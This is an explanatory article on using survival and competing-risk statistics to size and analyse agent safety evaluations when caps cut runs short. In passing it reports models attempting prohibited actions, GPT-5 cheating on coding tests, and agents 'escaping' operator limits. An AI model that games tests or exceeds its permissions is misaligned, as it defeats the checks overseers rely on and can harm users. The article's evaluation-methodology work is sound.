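# How many agent runs a safety evaluation needs when time and step limits cut runs short

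## Agent runs that hit a limit, and the statistics of censored patients

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A safety evaluation runs an agent on test tasks and records whether it does anything it should not, such as deleting a customer's files or sending private data to a stranger. Agents can run for a very long time, so evaluators set limits on steps, text, money or hours and stop any run that reaches one. They then don't know what the agent would have done next. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a drug trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis to work out how many patients a trial needs and how much information is lost when observations are unfinished.

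### Two versions of an agent under a cap

In the simplest comparison, a developer tests two versions of an agent, one with a safety change (such as rewritten instructions or an extra round of training) and one without it. Both versions face the same scenarios. A scenario is a task and the environment in which the agent attempts it, such as repairing a program on a test server where a password for the live system is within reach. An episode is one run of one version on one scenario. Each scenario usually gets several episodes because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Within an episode, the agent takes actions, such as tool calls, one at a time. The unsafe event is the first action that the evaluation counts as a safety failure, which in this example is using the password. The developer wants to know whether the change makes unsafe events rarer.

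Every episode also runs under a cap, meaning any limit that stops it from outside. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, gives two reasons for caps. Agents get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and a single command can hang forever. Inspect can cap clock time, working time (clock time minus waiting, for example for a busy model server), messages, turns (calls to the model), tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost, and evaluators can combine these caps. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has separate budgets for requests, output and tool calls in addition to its time limits.

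These units are not interchangeable, because the analysis has to measure every episode on the same time scale. For most purposes, the best scale is the number of actions. A cap of 40 actions stops every episode at the same point on that scale, but a cap of 500,000 tokens may stop an agent that deliberates at length before each step at action 15 and let a terse one reach action 60. If a safety change makes the agent deliberate more, the changed version takes fewer actions under a token cap, and this alone lowers its raw count of unsafe events.

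A truncated episode is one that a limit stops before it ends by itself. According to UK AISI, Inspect still scores these episodes, nearly always as "incorrect". That is reasonable enough for a test of ability, since the agent did not finish the task within its budget. Safety tests have no such natural default. If a limit stops an agent at action 40 with a clean record, we know only that it behaved well for 40 actions. Scoring the run as "safe" assumes that the agent would have kept behaving well, and scoring it as "failed" counts a failure that nobody observed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not distinguish an exhausted budget from a failure.

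### The drug trial

In *Comment*, a short paper on information loss in survival studies, Doss (2008) describes a typical five-year trial. Patients enter continuously during the first four years and are randomly assigned to the new treatment or the control group. The fifth year is only for follow-up. Some patients die during the study, so their survival times are known. Others die of unrelated causes, lose contact or are still alive at the end. For each of these patients, the statistician has a time t and knows only that the survival time is longer than t, which is called censoring. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the usual name is right-censoring, because the unseen event lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline.

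The parts of the trial and of the evaluation match as follows.

| Drug trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Episode |
| New treatment or control | Version with or without the safety change |
| Day since entry | Action since the start |
| Death from the disease | Unsafe event |
| Close of the trial | Cap |
| Loss of contact | Crash of the test server |
| Death from another cause | Episode that ends by itself without an unsafe event |

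Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model generates to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They compare reaching the end of their sampling budget to a patient's withdrawal or the end of a clinical trial. The comparison matters most when failures are rare. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe and each prompt gets ten responses, almost every observation is censored. In their study, though, the equivalent of a patient is a prompt, and time is measured in whole responses.

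*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closer to the agent case. It reports 84,540 episodes of a game modelled on the marshmallow test for children, in which an agent chooses at each of 20 steps between waiting for a larger reward and taking a smaller one at once. The event was taking the smaller reward, which happened in about one episode in six. The analysis treated the rest as right-censored at step 20 and estimated how the risk changed from step to step. Two other papers, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), define an agent's capped running time as a trial statistician would, as the smaller of an event time and a censoring time. Because the event in both is the point at which the task is settled or finished, safety evaluations can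 use their mathematics but not their findings.

The first mismatch is that patients join a trial at different times and so have different lengths of follow-up, while episodes usually share one cap. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1977), a guide for physicians, measures each patient's time from that patient's own date of randomisation. In Doss's trial, someone who joins in the first week can contribute almost five years, and someone who joins at the end of the fourth year only one. Censoring times therefore spread over four years, and the information about years two to five comes from the early entrants. If episodes share a cap on actions and nothing else interrupts them, they all have the same follow-up, and the share still free of an unsafe event at action 20 is a simple fraction. No episode provides information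 past the cap. Caps on tokens or clock time bring back some of the spread, because they fall at different actions in different episodes.

### Six episodes by hand

Suppose a small evaluation has a cap of 40 actions and a second cap on tokens, and it yields these six invented episodes.

| Episode | Safety change | Last action observed | What happened there | Censoring indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
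| 1 | no | 5 | unsafe event | 1 |
| 2 | no | 10 | unsafe event | 1 |
| 3 | no | 40 | action cap | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 12 | token cap | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 20 | unsafe event | 1 |
| 6 | yes | 40 | action cap | 0 |

The event time T is the action at which the unsafe event occurs, or would have occurred if the run had continued. The censoring time C is the action at which a cap ends the run. The log holds only the smaller of the two, min(T, C), and the censoring indicator, which is 1 if the event came first and 0 if the cap did. (Despite the name, 1 means that the time is *not* censored.) The log entry for episode 4 is 12 and 0, so T is some unknown number above 12.

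Two functions describe such data. The survival function S(t) is the probability that an episode gets past action t without an unsafe event. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the event happens at action t, given that it has not happened before. Either function can be calculated from the other.

A crude estimate of S(40) counts truncated episodes as safe, which gives 3 out of 6, or 50%. Another crude method drops them, and then every remaining episode is unsafe. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both errors with an observation that Peto and colleagues put in terms of days: to live 31 days, a patient has to live 30 days and then one more. The probability of lasting a long time is a product of probabilities of lasting one more step, and each factor can come from whichever patients were still under observation at that step. For the six episodes, both versions together, the calculation runs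 like this:

- At action 5 all six episodes are at risk and one has the event. The estimate falls to 5/6, or 0.83.
- At action 10 five are at risk and one has the event. The estimate becomes 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.67.
- At action 12 the token cap removes episode 4. The estimate stays where it is, but the number at risk drops to three.
- At action 20 one of those three has the event, so the estimate becomes 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44.
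- From there the curve is flat until action 40, where the cap stops the last two episodes.

If d of the n episodes at risk have the event at a given action, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − d/n. The result is 44%, compared with 50% from the crude count. The difference comes entirely from episode 4, which the crude count treated as if it had taken 28 more clean actions. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that episode 4 had the same risk of the event after action 12 as the episodes still running. Clark and colleagues call this kind of censoring uninformative, and they warn that standard methods fail when censoring is informative.

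A larger sample shows the gain when the assumption holds. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 subjects with a true median event time of 25 and censored about 31% of the observations. The Kaplan-Meier median was 25.09. Dropping the censored subjects lowered it to 22.06, because subjects with long event times are the most likely to be censored.

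The log-rank test can compare the two versions. For each event, it calculates how many events each version would be expected to have if the change made no difference. At action 5, three episodes of each version are at risk, so each version is expected to have 0.5 events. At action 10, two episodes without the change and three with it are at risk, so the expected numbers are 0.4 and 0.6. At action 20, they are 0.33 and 0.67. In total, the version without the change was expected to have 1.23 events and had 2, while the version with it was expected to have 1.77 and had 1. Dividing observed by expected events gives 1.62 without the change and 0.57 with it. Dividing 0.57 by 1.62 gives 0.35, a rough estimate of the hazard ratio, which is the hazard with the change divided by the hazard without it. A ratio of 1 would mean the change had no effect.

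Clark and colleagues analyse a lung-cancer trial that shows why the timing of events is worth recording. Among its 164 patients, the disease returned in 81% of those who had radiotherapy alone and 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. That gap looks modest, but the median time to relapse was 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second, and the hazard ratio was 0.58. In an agent evaluation, a count of unsafe events taken at action 40 would likewise miss a change that only postpones them from action 10 to action 35.

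The Cox model estimates the same ratio by regression and can also adjust for other variables, such as the scenario. It sets the hazard of an episode to h₀(t) × exp(βZ), where Z is 1 with the safety change and 0 without it, so exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. For example, it could be high in the first few actions, when the agent comes across the password, and low later. But the model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the safety change multiplies the hazard by the same number at action 3 as at action 35.

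### Chance differences and missed effects

A hazard ratio of 0.35 from six episodes could easily be luck. The log-rank test checks how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. For each version, it squares the gap between observed and expected events and divides by the expected number, then adds the two results. Here the sum is 0.81, which corresponds to a P-value of about 0.37, though this figure is rough with so few events. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in the first part of the same guide, define the P-value as the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone if the two treatments are in fact equivalent. They warn that a P-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% probability that the treatments are equivalent, a misreading that persists today. Researchers call a difference significant when its P-value is below a chosen threshold, the significance level, which is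 usually 0.05. With two groups, the sum must exceed 3.84 to be significant at that level.

In a clinical trial, the patients who would have done well anyway can end up in one group by chance and skew the result. An evaluation can avoid most of that risk by running both versions on identical scenarios, but runs of the same agent will still vary.

The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Peto and colleagues consider a treatment that prevents a third of deaths, which would be a large advance in most diseases. They report that a trial in which about 250 patients die has more than a 95% chance of detecting this effect, while a trial with about 25 deaths has a 25% chance. A small evaluation that finds "no significant difference" between two versions of an agent may have had little chance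 of detecting one.

### Two meanings of truncation

The word "truncated" is familiar to engineers from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, from the manual for the training software Gymnasium, uses "termination" for an episode that reaches one of the task's end states and "truncation" for one that an outside condition stops. Older versions of the software signalled both as "done", and many users never noticed the difference. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the four leading online tutorials on a standard learning algorithm handled truncation correctly in July 2022. The others assumed that a truncated episode would have earned no further reward. A trial statistician would make the same error by recording that a living patient died on the day the trial closed.

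A time limit can also be part of the task, in which case the Farama Foundation counts reaching it as termination. In the marshmallow game, for example, agents see the step number, and those that wait through all 20 steps collect the larger reward, so the game has no step 21. Bogdanov and colleagues' curves are correct up to step 20, but the episodes they label as censored are complete.

Statisticians use "truncation" for subjects who never enter the sample. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a fleet of power transformers monitored since 1980, in which units that failed before 1980 are absent from the data. Alligon and colleagues show by simulation that ignoring such absences makes survival look better than it is. An evaluator who kept only the logs of episodes lasting at least ten actions would produce this kind of truncation, and would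 remove episode 1 from the table above. Episode 4 does have a row, with a time and an indicator, so statisticians would call it a right-censored observation, even though engineers call such an episode truncated.

Anyone planning such a comparison has to settle two questions before running the first episode. The first is how many episodes would give a good chance of detecting a safety change that works. The second is how much more the developer would have learned about the change if the caps had not cut off episodes 3, 4 and 6 before their outcomes were known, and whether spending the same money on new episodes would have taught the developer more.

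## How an episode can end, and what a cut-off episode leaves unknown

Both questions depend on how episodes end. Each of the six invented episodes either had an unsafe event or hit a cap, but agents can also finish their tasks or give up. An agent that has repaired the program and closed its session will never use the password, but one stopped by a cap at action 40 might have used it at action 41. If the log marks both runs as "no failure", nobody can tell afterwards which one was cut off.

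### Four endings

Bouke models an agent's run as a process with these endings:

- Authorised completion: the agent finishes the task within its permissions.
- Safe stop: the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, and takes no further action.
- Escape: an action has an effect outside the limits that the operator set. This corresponds to the unsafe event.
- Cap: the budget runs out before any of the other three has happened.

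A monitor that can halt the agent adds a fifth ending.

An attempt that the environment blocks does not end the run, so Bouke splits the hazard of an escape, e, into the probability a that the agent attempts something forbidden at a given action and the probability b that the attempt succeeds, so that e = a × b. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. An evaluator who counts typing the password as the unsafe event measures a, while one who counts only successful logins measures a × b and could halve it by tightening the server's permissions without changing the agent.

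Safe stops may explain large effects, but they are easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong in them. On coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of runs, but in only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Bouke reads this as consistent with more safe stops. But the benchmark did not record stops as an outcome, so the option may also have changed how inclined the model was to cheat.

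The environment also has to let the agent stop. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task with a command that a misconfiguration had disabled, and then tried to give up seven more times. Estimating its hazard of stopping safely from a log of endings would give zero, despite these attempts.

### The probability of an unsafe event before a cap

Statisticians call events competing risks when one rules out another, as a fatal heart attack rules out a later death from cancer. Completion and safe stops are competing risks for the unsafe event because either one ends the episode before it can happen. Two quantities describe such data. The cause-specific hazard is the probability that an episode still running will end in a particular way at the next action. The cumulative incidence is the probability that an episode has ended in that way by a given action.

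Bouke's formula connects the two when the hazards are constant. Let e be the hazard of the unsafe event and h the total hazard of ending, which is the sum of the hazards of an unsafe event, completion and a safe stop. An episode reaches action t only if nothing has ended it in the t − 1 actions before, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). Multiplying by e gives the probability that the unsafe event happens exactly at action t. The sum over all actions up to a cap of K is a geometric series:

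F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The factor e/h is the share of endings that are unsafe. The bracket is the share of episodes that end before reaching the cap.

Suppose an agent has an unsafe hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.02 per action, with a cap of 50 actions. The total hazard h is then 0.03, and the incidence of unsafe events is F(50) = 1/3 × (1 − 0.97^50), or about 26%. Another 52% of episodes end in completion, and the cap stops the remaining 22%. If a safety change makes the agent hand doubtful tasks to a person, adding a safe-stop hazard of 0.02, the total hazard rises to 0.05 and the incidence of unsafe events falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 18%. The incidence falls because the agent takes fewer actions on average, while the unsafe hazard per action is still 0.01.

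A Cox model of the unsafe event would not detect this improvement, because it compares the hazards among episodes that are still running. These are 0.01 in both versions, so the true hazard ratio is 1. The log-rank test would not detect it either. It calculates the expected number of unsafe events from the number of episodes still running. The changed version has fewer of these, so its expected count is lower too. At the usual threshold, about one evaluation in twenty would show a significant difference by chance, however many episodes the developer ran.

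The Kaplan-Meier method fails in another way if completions and safe stops are treated as censoring. Doing so means assuming that finished episodes would have kept facing the same risk as the running ones. The estimated probability of an unsafe event by action 50 then becomes 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, for both versions, which is the probability for an agent that never finishes or gives up.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator, which Bouke recommends, avoids this error. To see how it works, suppose that episode 3 in the earlier table had completed its task at action 15 instead of reaching the cap. The estimator keeps track of the share of episodes still running and divides each loss among the endings:

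- At action 5, one of six episodes has an unsafe event. The unsafe incidence is 1/6, or 0.17, and the share still running is 0.83.
- At action 10, one of the remaining five has one. This adds 0.83 × 1/5, so the incidence is 0.33 and the running share 0.67.
- At action 12, the token cap removes episode 4 and leaves three under observation. Neither share changes.
- At action 15, one of the three completes its task. The running share falls to 0.44, but the unsafe incidence stays at 0.33.
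- At action 20, one of the last two has an unsafe event, which adds 0.44 × 1/2. The unsafe incidence ends at 0.56.

Completion and still running each have a probability of 0.22, which brings the total to 1. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats the completion as censored would put the unsafe probability at 0.67. If all episodes share one cap on actions and nothing else interrupts them, the estimator that counts completion as a separate outcome reduces to the number of unsafe events divided by the number of episodes.

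The formula also gives the longest cap a developer can allow. If the developer accepts unsafe events in at most 25% of episodes, that cap is 45 actions for the unchanged agent. The version with safe stops needs no cap for this purpose, because its incidence cannot exceed e/h, which is 20%. Bouke warns that such a limit holds only while the hazards stay constant and do not depend on the budget.

Real hazards may be far from constant. In Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow game, 6.2% of agents took the smaller reward at the first step. At a constant hazard of 6.2% per step, 72% would have taken it within 20 steps, but only about 17% did. Most of the risk came early, and it differed greatly between models.

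### What the Fine-Gray model answers

The Fine-Gray model is a regression that models the cumulative incidence directly. It resembles the Cox model, except that an episode that ends in completion or a safe stop stays in the group at risk instead of being removed. The episode is treated as one that has not had an unsafe event and never will. The subdistribution hazard is therefore the probability of an unsafe event at the next action among all episodes that have not had one yet, whether or not they are still running.

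Counting finished runs as "at risk" seems odd. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) aims to explain why it works. It defines a reduction factor, the proportion of the Fine-Gray risk group that has not yet had a competing event. Multiplying the cause-specific hazard by this factor gives the subdistribution hazard. At action 50 in the worked case, the cause-specific hazard is 0.01 for both agents, but the factor is about 30% for the unchanged agent and 10% for the one with safe stops. Their subdistribution hazards are therefore 0.003 and 0.001.

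The ratio of the two subdistribution hazards thus starts at 1 and falls to about 0.33 by action 50. *Rare Event Approximation Between Subdistribution Hazard Ratio and Cause-specific Hazard Ratio* has similar examples with invented patients, in which the cause-specific ratio stays at 0.2 while the subdistribution ratio drifts up or down. The Fine-Gray model assumes that the subdistribution ratio is constant, so fitting it to the worked case would give an average of about 0.68. That average correctly indicates fewer unsafe events, but it does not describe the effect at any particular action.

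According to *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*, the cause-specific Cox model suits questions about causes, such as whether an exposure contributes to a disease, while the Fine-Gray ratio relates to the probability of having the event by a given time. A developer who wants to understand a change to an agent needs the Cox model, which shows whether the change made each further action safer, along with the same analysis for completions and safe stops. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the Fine-Gray model, which shows whether the change made an unsafe event less likely over the whole episode. Reporting the cumulative incidence of every ending for both versions of the agent avoids the constant-ratio assumption.

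### The question decides what is missing

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which issues common guidelines for drug trials, made the idea central in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1). Under the guideline, researchers should define the estimand before they design the trial and state how it treats intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, such as a patient switching to another drug.

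ICH counts a cancer patient's switch to another treatment as an intercurrent event, so researchers have to decide what they want to know about patients who switch. It does not count the end of the trial as one. If the trial closes before a patient has had the event being studied, the outcome is missing, and the statistical analysis has to deal with the gap. This reasoning fits drug trials because the closing date has nothing to do with the treatment, and patients go on living after it.

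The effect of a cap on an agent's actions depends on whether the cap will also apply in real use. If the evaluator chose 50 actions to save money and customers will run the agent for 200, the cap is like the closing date, because it leaves unknown what the agent would have done next. If the product itself stops after 50 actions, the cap is part of what the developer is testing, and no later actions are missing.

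To show how much depends on this, the table applies four plausible estimands to three versions of the agent: the one from the worked case, the one with safe stops, and one that double-checks everything and so takes twice as many actions to complete the task or do something unsafe. This third version has an unsafe hazard of 0.005 and a completion hazard of 0.01.

| Estimand | Unchanged | With safe stops | Half speed | Does a truncated episode have a known outcome? |
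|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe within this cap (50 actions) | 26% | 18% | 18% | yes |
| Unsafe within a longer deployment limit (200 actions) | 33% | 20% | 32% | no |
| Unsafe if left to run | 33% | 20% | 33% | no |
| Unsafe or unfinished at action 50 | 48% | 26% | 65% | yes |

The two changes look equally good within the cap. Over 200 actions, the safe stops still help, but the slower pace makes almost no difference because it mostly delays unsafe events until after the cap. The Cox model would wrongly rank the slower agent above the safe stops for that deployment, with hazard ratios of 0.5 and 1 respectively.

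The share of missing outcomes also changes with the row. The cap stops 22% of the unchanged agent's episodes. None of these has a missing outcome for "unsafe within this cap", since the evaluator has seen all 50 actions and found nothing, but all of them do for "unsafe if left to run". Without assumptions about what happens after action 50, the data only give a range for that second outcome, from 26% if every truncated episode would have ended safely to 48% if every one would have become unsafe. The range is 18% to 26% with safe stops and 18% to 65% at half speed. The upper ends match the last row of the table because "unsafe or unfinished" counts every truncated episode as if it were unsafe.

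These choices can be named after ICH's strategies for intercurrent events. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates several of these strategies with a pain trial in which some patients take extra painkillers against the rules. A treatment-policy strategy uses those patients' pain scores as they are. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the scores would have been without the extra painkillers. A composite strategy makes taking them part of the outcome, for example by assigning the worst score. For capped runs, "unsafe within this cap" follows the treatment-policy strategy, the two middle rows follow the hypothetical strategy, and "unsafe or unfinished" follows the composite strategy.

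*From Concept to Claim* also defines the remaining two strategies. "While on treatment" measures the response only until the intercurrent event occurs. For agents, this means unsafe events per action taken, which is again the cause-specific hazard. "Principal stratification" restricts the analysis to patients who would not have the intercurrent event under either treatment. For agents, this means episodes that would finish before the cap in both versions. An evaluator cannot identify these episodes because each run belongs to only one version.

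ICH notes that some hypothetical scenarios are likely to be of more interest than others. Its example is a trial that must offer extra medication for ethical reasons, where the researchers may want to know how patients would fare without it. For an agent, the most useful scenario is the one it will meet in deployment. A 200-action limit qualifies if customers will run the agent for that long. The "if left to run" scenario suits only agents that reliably finish, since operators eventually run out of money or patience. The outcome under the longer limit is usually the better estimand, though the evaluator still has to test up to that limit or justify an assumption about the hazards beyond the cap.

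The guideline gives less help with completions and safe stops, which are competing events. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* notes that the guideline does not discuss such events, so it is unclear which of its strategies applies to them. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* lists several possible targets, including the total effect on the cumulative incidence and the effect that would remain if nobody could have the competing event. In the worked case, the safe stops have a total effect of about eight percentage points, but would have none if agents could neither finish nor stop. The total effect is the natural choice for a deployed agent, which is allowed to do both. The second effect matters if the stop command may fail in deployment, as it did for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

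### Was anything missing from the marshmallow game?

The marshmallow game is a good test of the idea because the episodes that Bogdanov and colleagues label as censored had run to the end of the game. Agents took the smaller reward in 14,025 of the 84,540 episodes (16.6%, though the paper gives 17.6%). Under Bouke's classification, the rest ended in authorised completion, so no data were missing on whether an agent gives in before the end.

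Labelling an agent that waited to the end "censored" does not distort the estimates. The regression uses one row of data per agent and step, marked 1 if the agent took the reward at that step and 0 if it waited, so such an agent contributes 20 zeros with or without the label. The label therefore does not affect results such as the 8.65 times higher odds of giving in at each step for agents told to act as a child rather than an adult. It also does not affect the average number of steps before taking the reward, 16.5, which is explicitly restricted to the 20 steps of the game.

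Labeling these episodes "censored" would harm planning, because someone who reads that about 83% of the observations are censored may conclude that the study lost most of its information and that longer episodes would recover it. But a 40-step game would be a different game with a later reward, and agents that knew about that reward might behave differently from the first step. Before counting an episode as censored, an evaluator should be able to say what would have happened next without the limit, and in the marshmallow game nothing would have happened.

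### Should a truncated episode count as a failure?

Many benchmarks avoid missing outcomes with a composite rule, which counts a cut-off episode as a failure. In *AGIBenchmark*, an episode that exhausts its budget is "an observed failure, not a missing value". The benchmark records exactly one reason why each episode ended. Of its 1,080 episodes, 823 ended with a submission and 165 with a text reply that contained no usable tool call. Another 46 reached a limit on output or requests, 35 ended because the software detected that the agent was stuck in a loop, and 11 ended because the server could not read a tool call.

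There are good arguments for the rule. An agent that needs unlimited time is no use to someone with a limited budget, and every model in *AGIBenchmark* had the same budget. The rule also keeps all episodes in the calculation, so no model can improve its score by running out of time on the hard tasks. *AGIBenchmark* treats technical breakdowns separately, much as ICH would. If the server fails, the operators rerun the episode with the same random seed. If it still has no score, the results show a range from the score with the episode counted as a failure to the score with it counted as a success.

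On the other hand, the score then depends on the limit. *AGIBenchmark* raised two output limits before its final runs because the old ones had cut off successful work by models that reason at length. A fixed list of endings can also hide differences. In *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), agents try to repair simulations of power grids, with at most 10 control actions and 2,400 seconds per case. The observed endings are success, timeout and an exhausted budget. The last category includes both systems that the limit stopped and systems that finished their own planned sequence without success.

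Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, show how much the choice can matter. They gave 2,787 competition mathematics questions to ten language models and collected ten answers per model and question, 278,700 in total. Generation stopped at 4,096 tokens, and 3.4% of the answers reached that cap. The analysis measures time in tokens, treats correct and incorrect completion as competing events, and treats unfinished answers as censored. These are the results for three of the models on the 1,387 questions that the authors held back for evaluation:

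| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |

Qwen3.5 9B scores nine points below Gemma4 31B if unfinished answers count as wrong, but the two are level if those answers are excluded. With unlimited tokens, Qwen3.5 9B would have been right between 88.2% and 97.9% of the time, and the data alone are not enough to narrow that range.

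In all ten models, the hazard of a correct completion, meaning the chance that an unfinished answer is completed correctly at the next token, rises early and then declines. The hazard of a wrong completion eventually overtakes it for Gemma4 31B but stays below it up to the cap for Qwen3.5. Counting unfinished answers as wrong is therefore probably harsher on Qwen3.5 than on Gemma4 31B, compared with what each model would have done with more tokens.

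Jiang and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts, from the question alone, the probability of each of the three states at any token budget. Its prediction error on new questions was 3% lower than that of a version with constant hazards. They then used it to choose a language model and a token limit for each question. At hypothetical prices, this cost 53% less than always using Gemma4 31B with the full limit, while the share of correct answers fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. The saving came largely from the choice of language model, since most of the chosen limits were still the full 4,096 tokens. The study covers single answers to questions with checkable solutions, not agents with tools, and it has no unsafe event. The method of giving each ending its own hazard does carry over to agent runs.

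In a safety evaluation, the composite "unsafe or unfinished" rule would penalize a developer for making an agent more careful, since it raises the half-speed agent's result from 18% to 65%. The opposite rule, which scores truncated episodes as safe, rewards agents for doing nothing, because an inactive agent takes no forbidden actions. One small model in *AGIBenchmark* completed none of its tasks in the standard condition but had a perfect record on the rules about forbidden actions. The composite rule makes sense where an unfinished run is itself dangerous, as with a half-completed database migration. Elsewhere, evaluators should report unsafe events and truncated episodes separately, so that readers can calculate either score.

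### What published evaluations record

None of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in Bouke's audit published everything needed to estimate the hazards of all the endings. Of these, 79 do not separate an exhausted budget from a failure, 90 do not state whether the agent knew its budget, and 58 do not record safe stops. The evaluations use 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Only 26 released any step-by-step records.

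The choice of estimand depends partly on whether the agent knew its budget. An agent that knows it has 50 actions may hurry or take risks near the end. The incidence measured at 50 actions is still correct for an agent that knows of such a limit, but it does not carry over to a limit of 200, because the hazards may change with the number of actions left. If the agent does not know its budget, an evaluator can run it once with a long cap and read off the results for every shorter cap. Jiang and colleagues do this with token limits, assuming that a lower cap would not have changed the text generated before that cap. Bouke's conditions also require the design to fix the cap in advance, and caps that depend on the agent's behaviour raise separate problems.

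The audit has weaknesses. One person did the first round of coding, and Bouke devised the model that defines what evaluations should report. A second coder independently coded a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first in only 73% to 77% of cases on whether an evaluation separates blocked attempts, separates exhausted budgets or releases its records. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the originals. The figure of 79 includes evaluations that never mention the distinction, some of which may make it internally. It rises to 90 if partial and unclear cases count. No evaluation has a complete record, even on the most generous reading of the unclear cases.

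A study of reasoning effort with 840 published runs came closest. It had fixed limits of 20 and 32 turns that the agents did not know about, separated exhausted budgets from failures, and logged both attempted and successful violations. It lacked only a code for agents that chose to stop. Bouke's proposed minimum for future evaluations would fill that gap. Evaluators would state the unit of action, the cap, and whether the agent knows the cap; count safe stops and exhausted budgets separately from failures; log blocked attempts; and publish at least the number of each kind of event at each step.

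## Why the number of unsafe events, not of episodes, sets the sample size

Suppose a developer is deciding how many episodes to run to test whether a safety change lowers the hazard of an unsafe event, using the log-rank test or a Cox model. The usual sample-size formula, from a 1983 paper by the biostatistician David Schoenfeld, gives the number of unsafe events needed. The number of episodes then depends on how often those events happen before the cap.

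### Each event as a draw from the episodes at risk

The log-rank test uses the data only at the actions where an unsafe event occurs. At each of these actions, a share p of the episodes still at risk belongs to the version with the safety change. If the change has no effect, every episode at risk is equally likely to be the one with the event, so the event comes from the changed version with probability p. If we count the event as 1 when it comes from the changed version and 0 otherwise, this count has mean p and variance p(1 − p).

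Subtracting p from each draw and adding up the results gives the log-rank score, which is the observed minus the expected number of events in the changed version. In the six invented episodes at the start, the changed version made up 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3 of the episodes at risk at the three events, so it was expected to have 1.77 events. It had 1, so the score is −0.77. The variances of the three draws are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22, which add up to 0.71 and give a standard deviation of 0.84. The score is therefore 0.91 standard deviations below zero, and significance at the 5% level requires 1.96.

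Dividing the score by its variance also gives an estimate of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The estimate is −1.08, or a ratio of 0.34, close to the earlier rough figure of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.03 to 3.5. With three events, the data are compatible both with a change that prevents almost all unsafe actions and with one that triples their hazard.

Now suppose the change works, with a hazard ratio HR below 1. Each changed episode has HR times the risk of an unchanged one, so the probability that the next event comes from the changed version falls from p to p × HR / (p × HR + 1 − p). For small effects this is close to p + p(1 − p) × ln HR, where ln HR is negative. On average, then, each event moves the score by p(1 − p) × ln HR. After D events the score has

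- a mean of D × p(1 − p) × ln HR, and
- a variance of about D × p(1 − p).

Dividing the mean by the square root of the variance shows how far from zero the score should lie, in standard deviations: √(D × p(1 − p)) × |ln HR|. A distance of exactly 1.96 would give only 50% power, because chance would put half of all results on the wrong side of the threshold. A normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard deviations short of its mean 20% of the time, so 80% power requires an expected distance of 1.96 + 0.84. Solving for D gives Schoenfeld's formula:

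D = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [p(1 − p)(ln HR)²]

Here z_α/2 is the 1.96 for the significance level and z_β the 0.84 for the power. With equal arms p is 1/2, and the formula simplifies to D = 4 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)². These are the events needed in both versions together, at 5% two-sided significance:

| Hazard ratio | Events for 80% power | Events for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 331 |
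| 0.8 | 631 | 845 |

The formula squares the logarithm, so detecting modest effects takes many events. gsDesign's *Overview of survival endpoint design*, from the manual of a software package for planning trials, also solves the formula for power, which is 43% with 100 events and a hazard ratio of 0.7.

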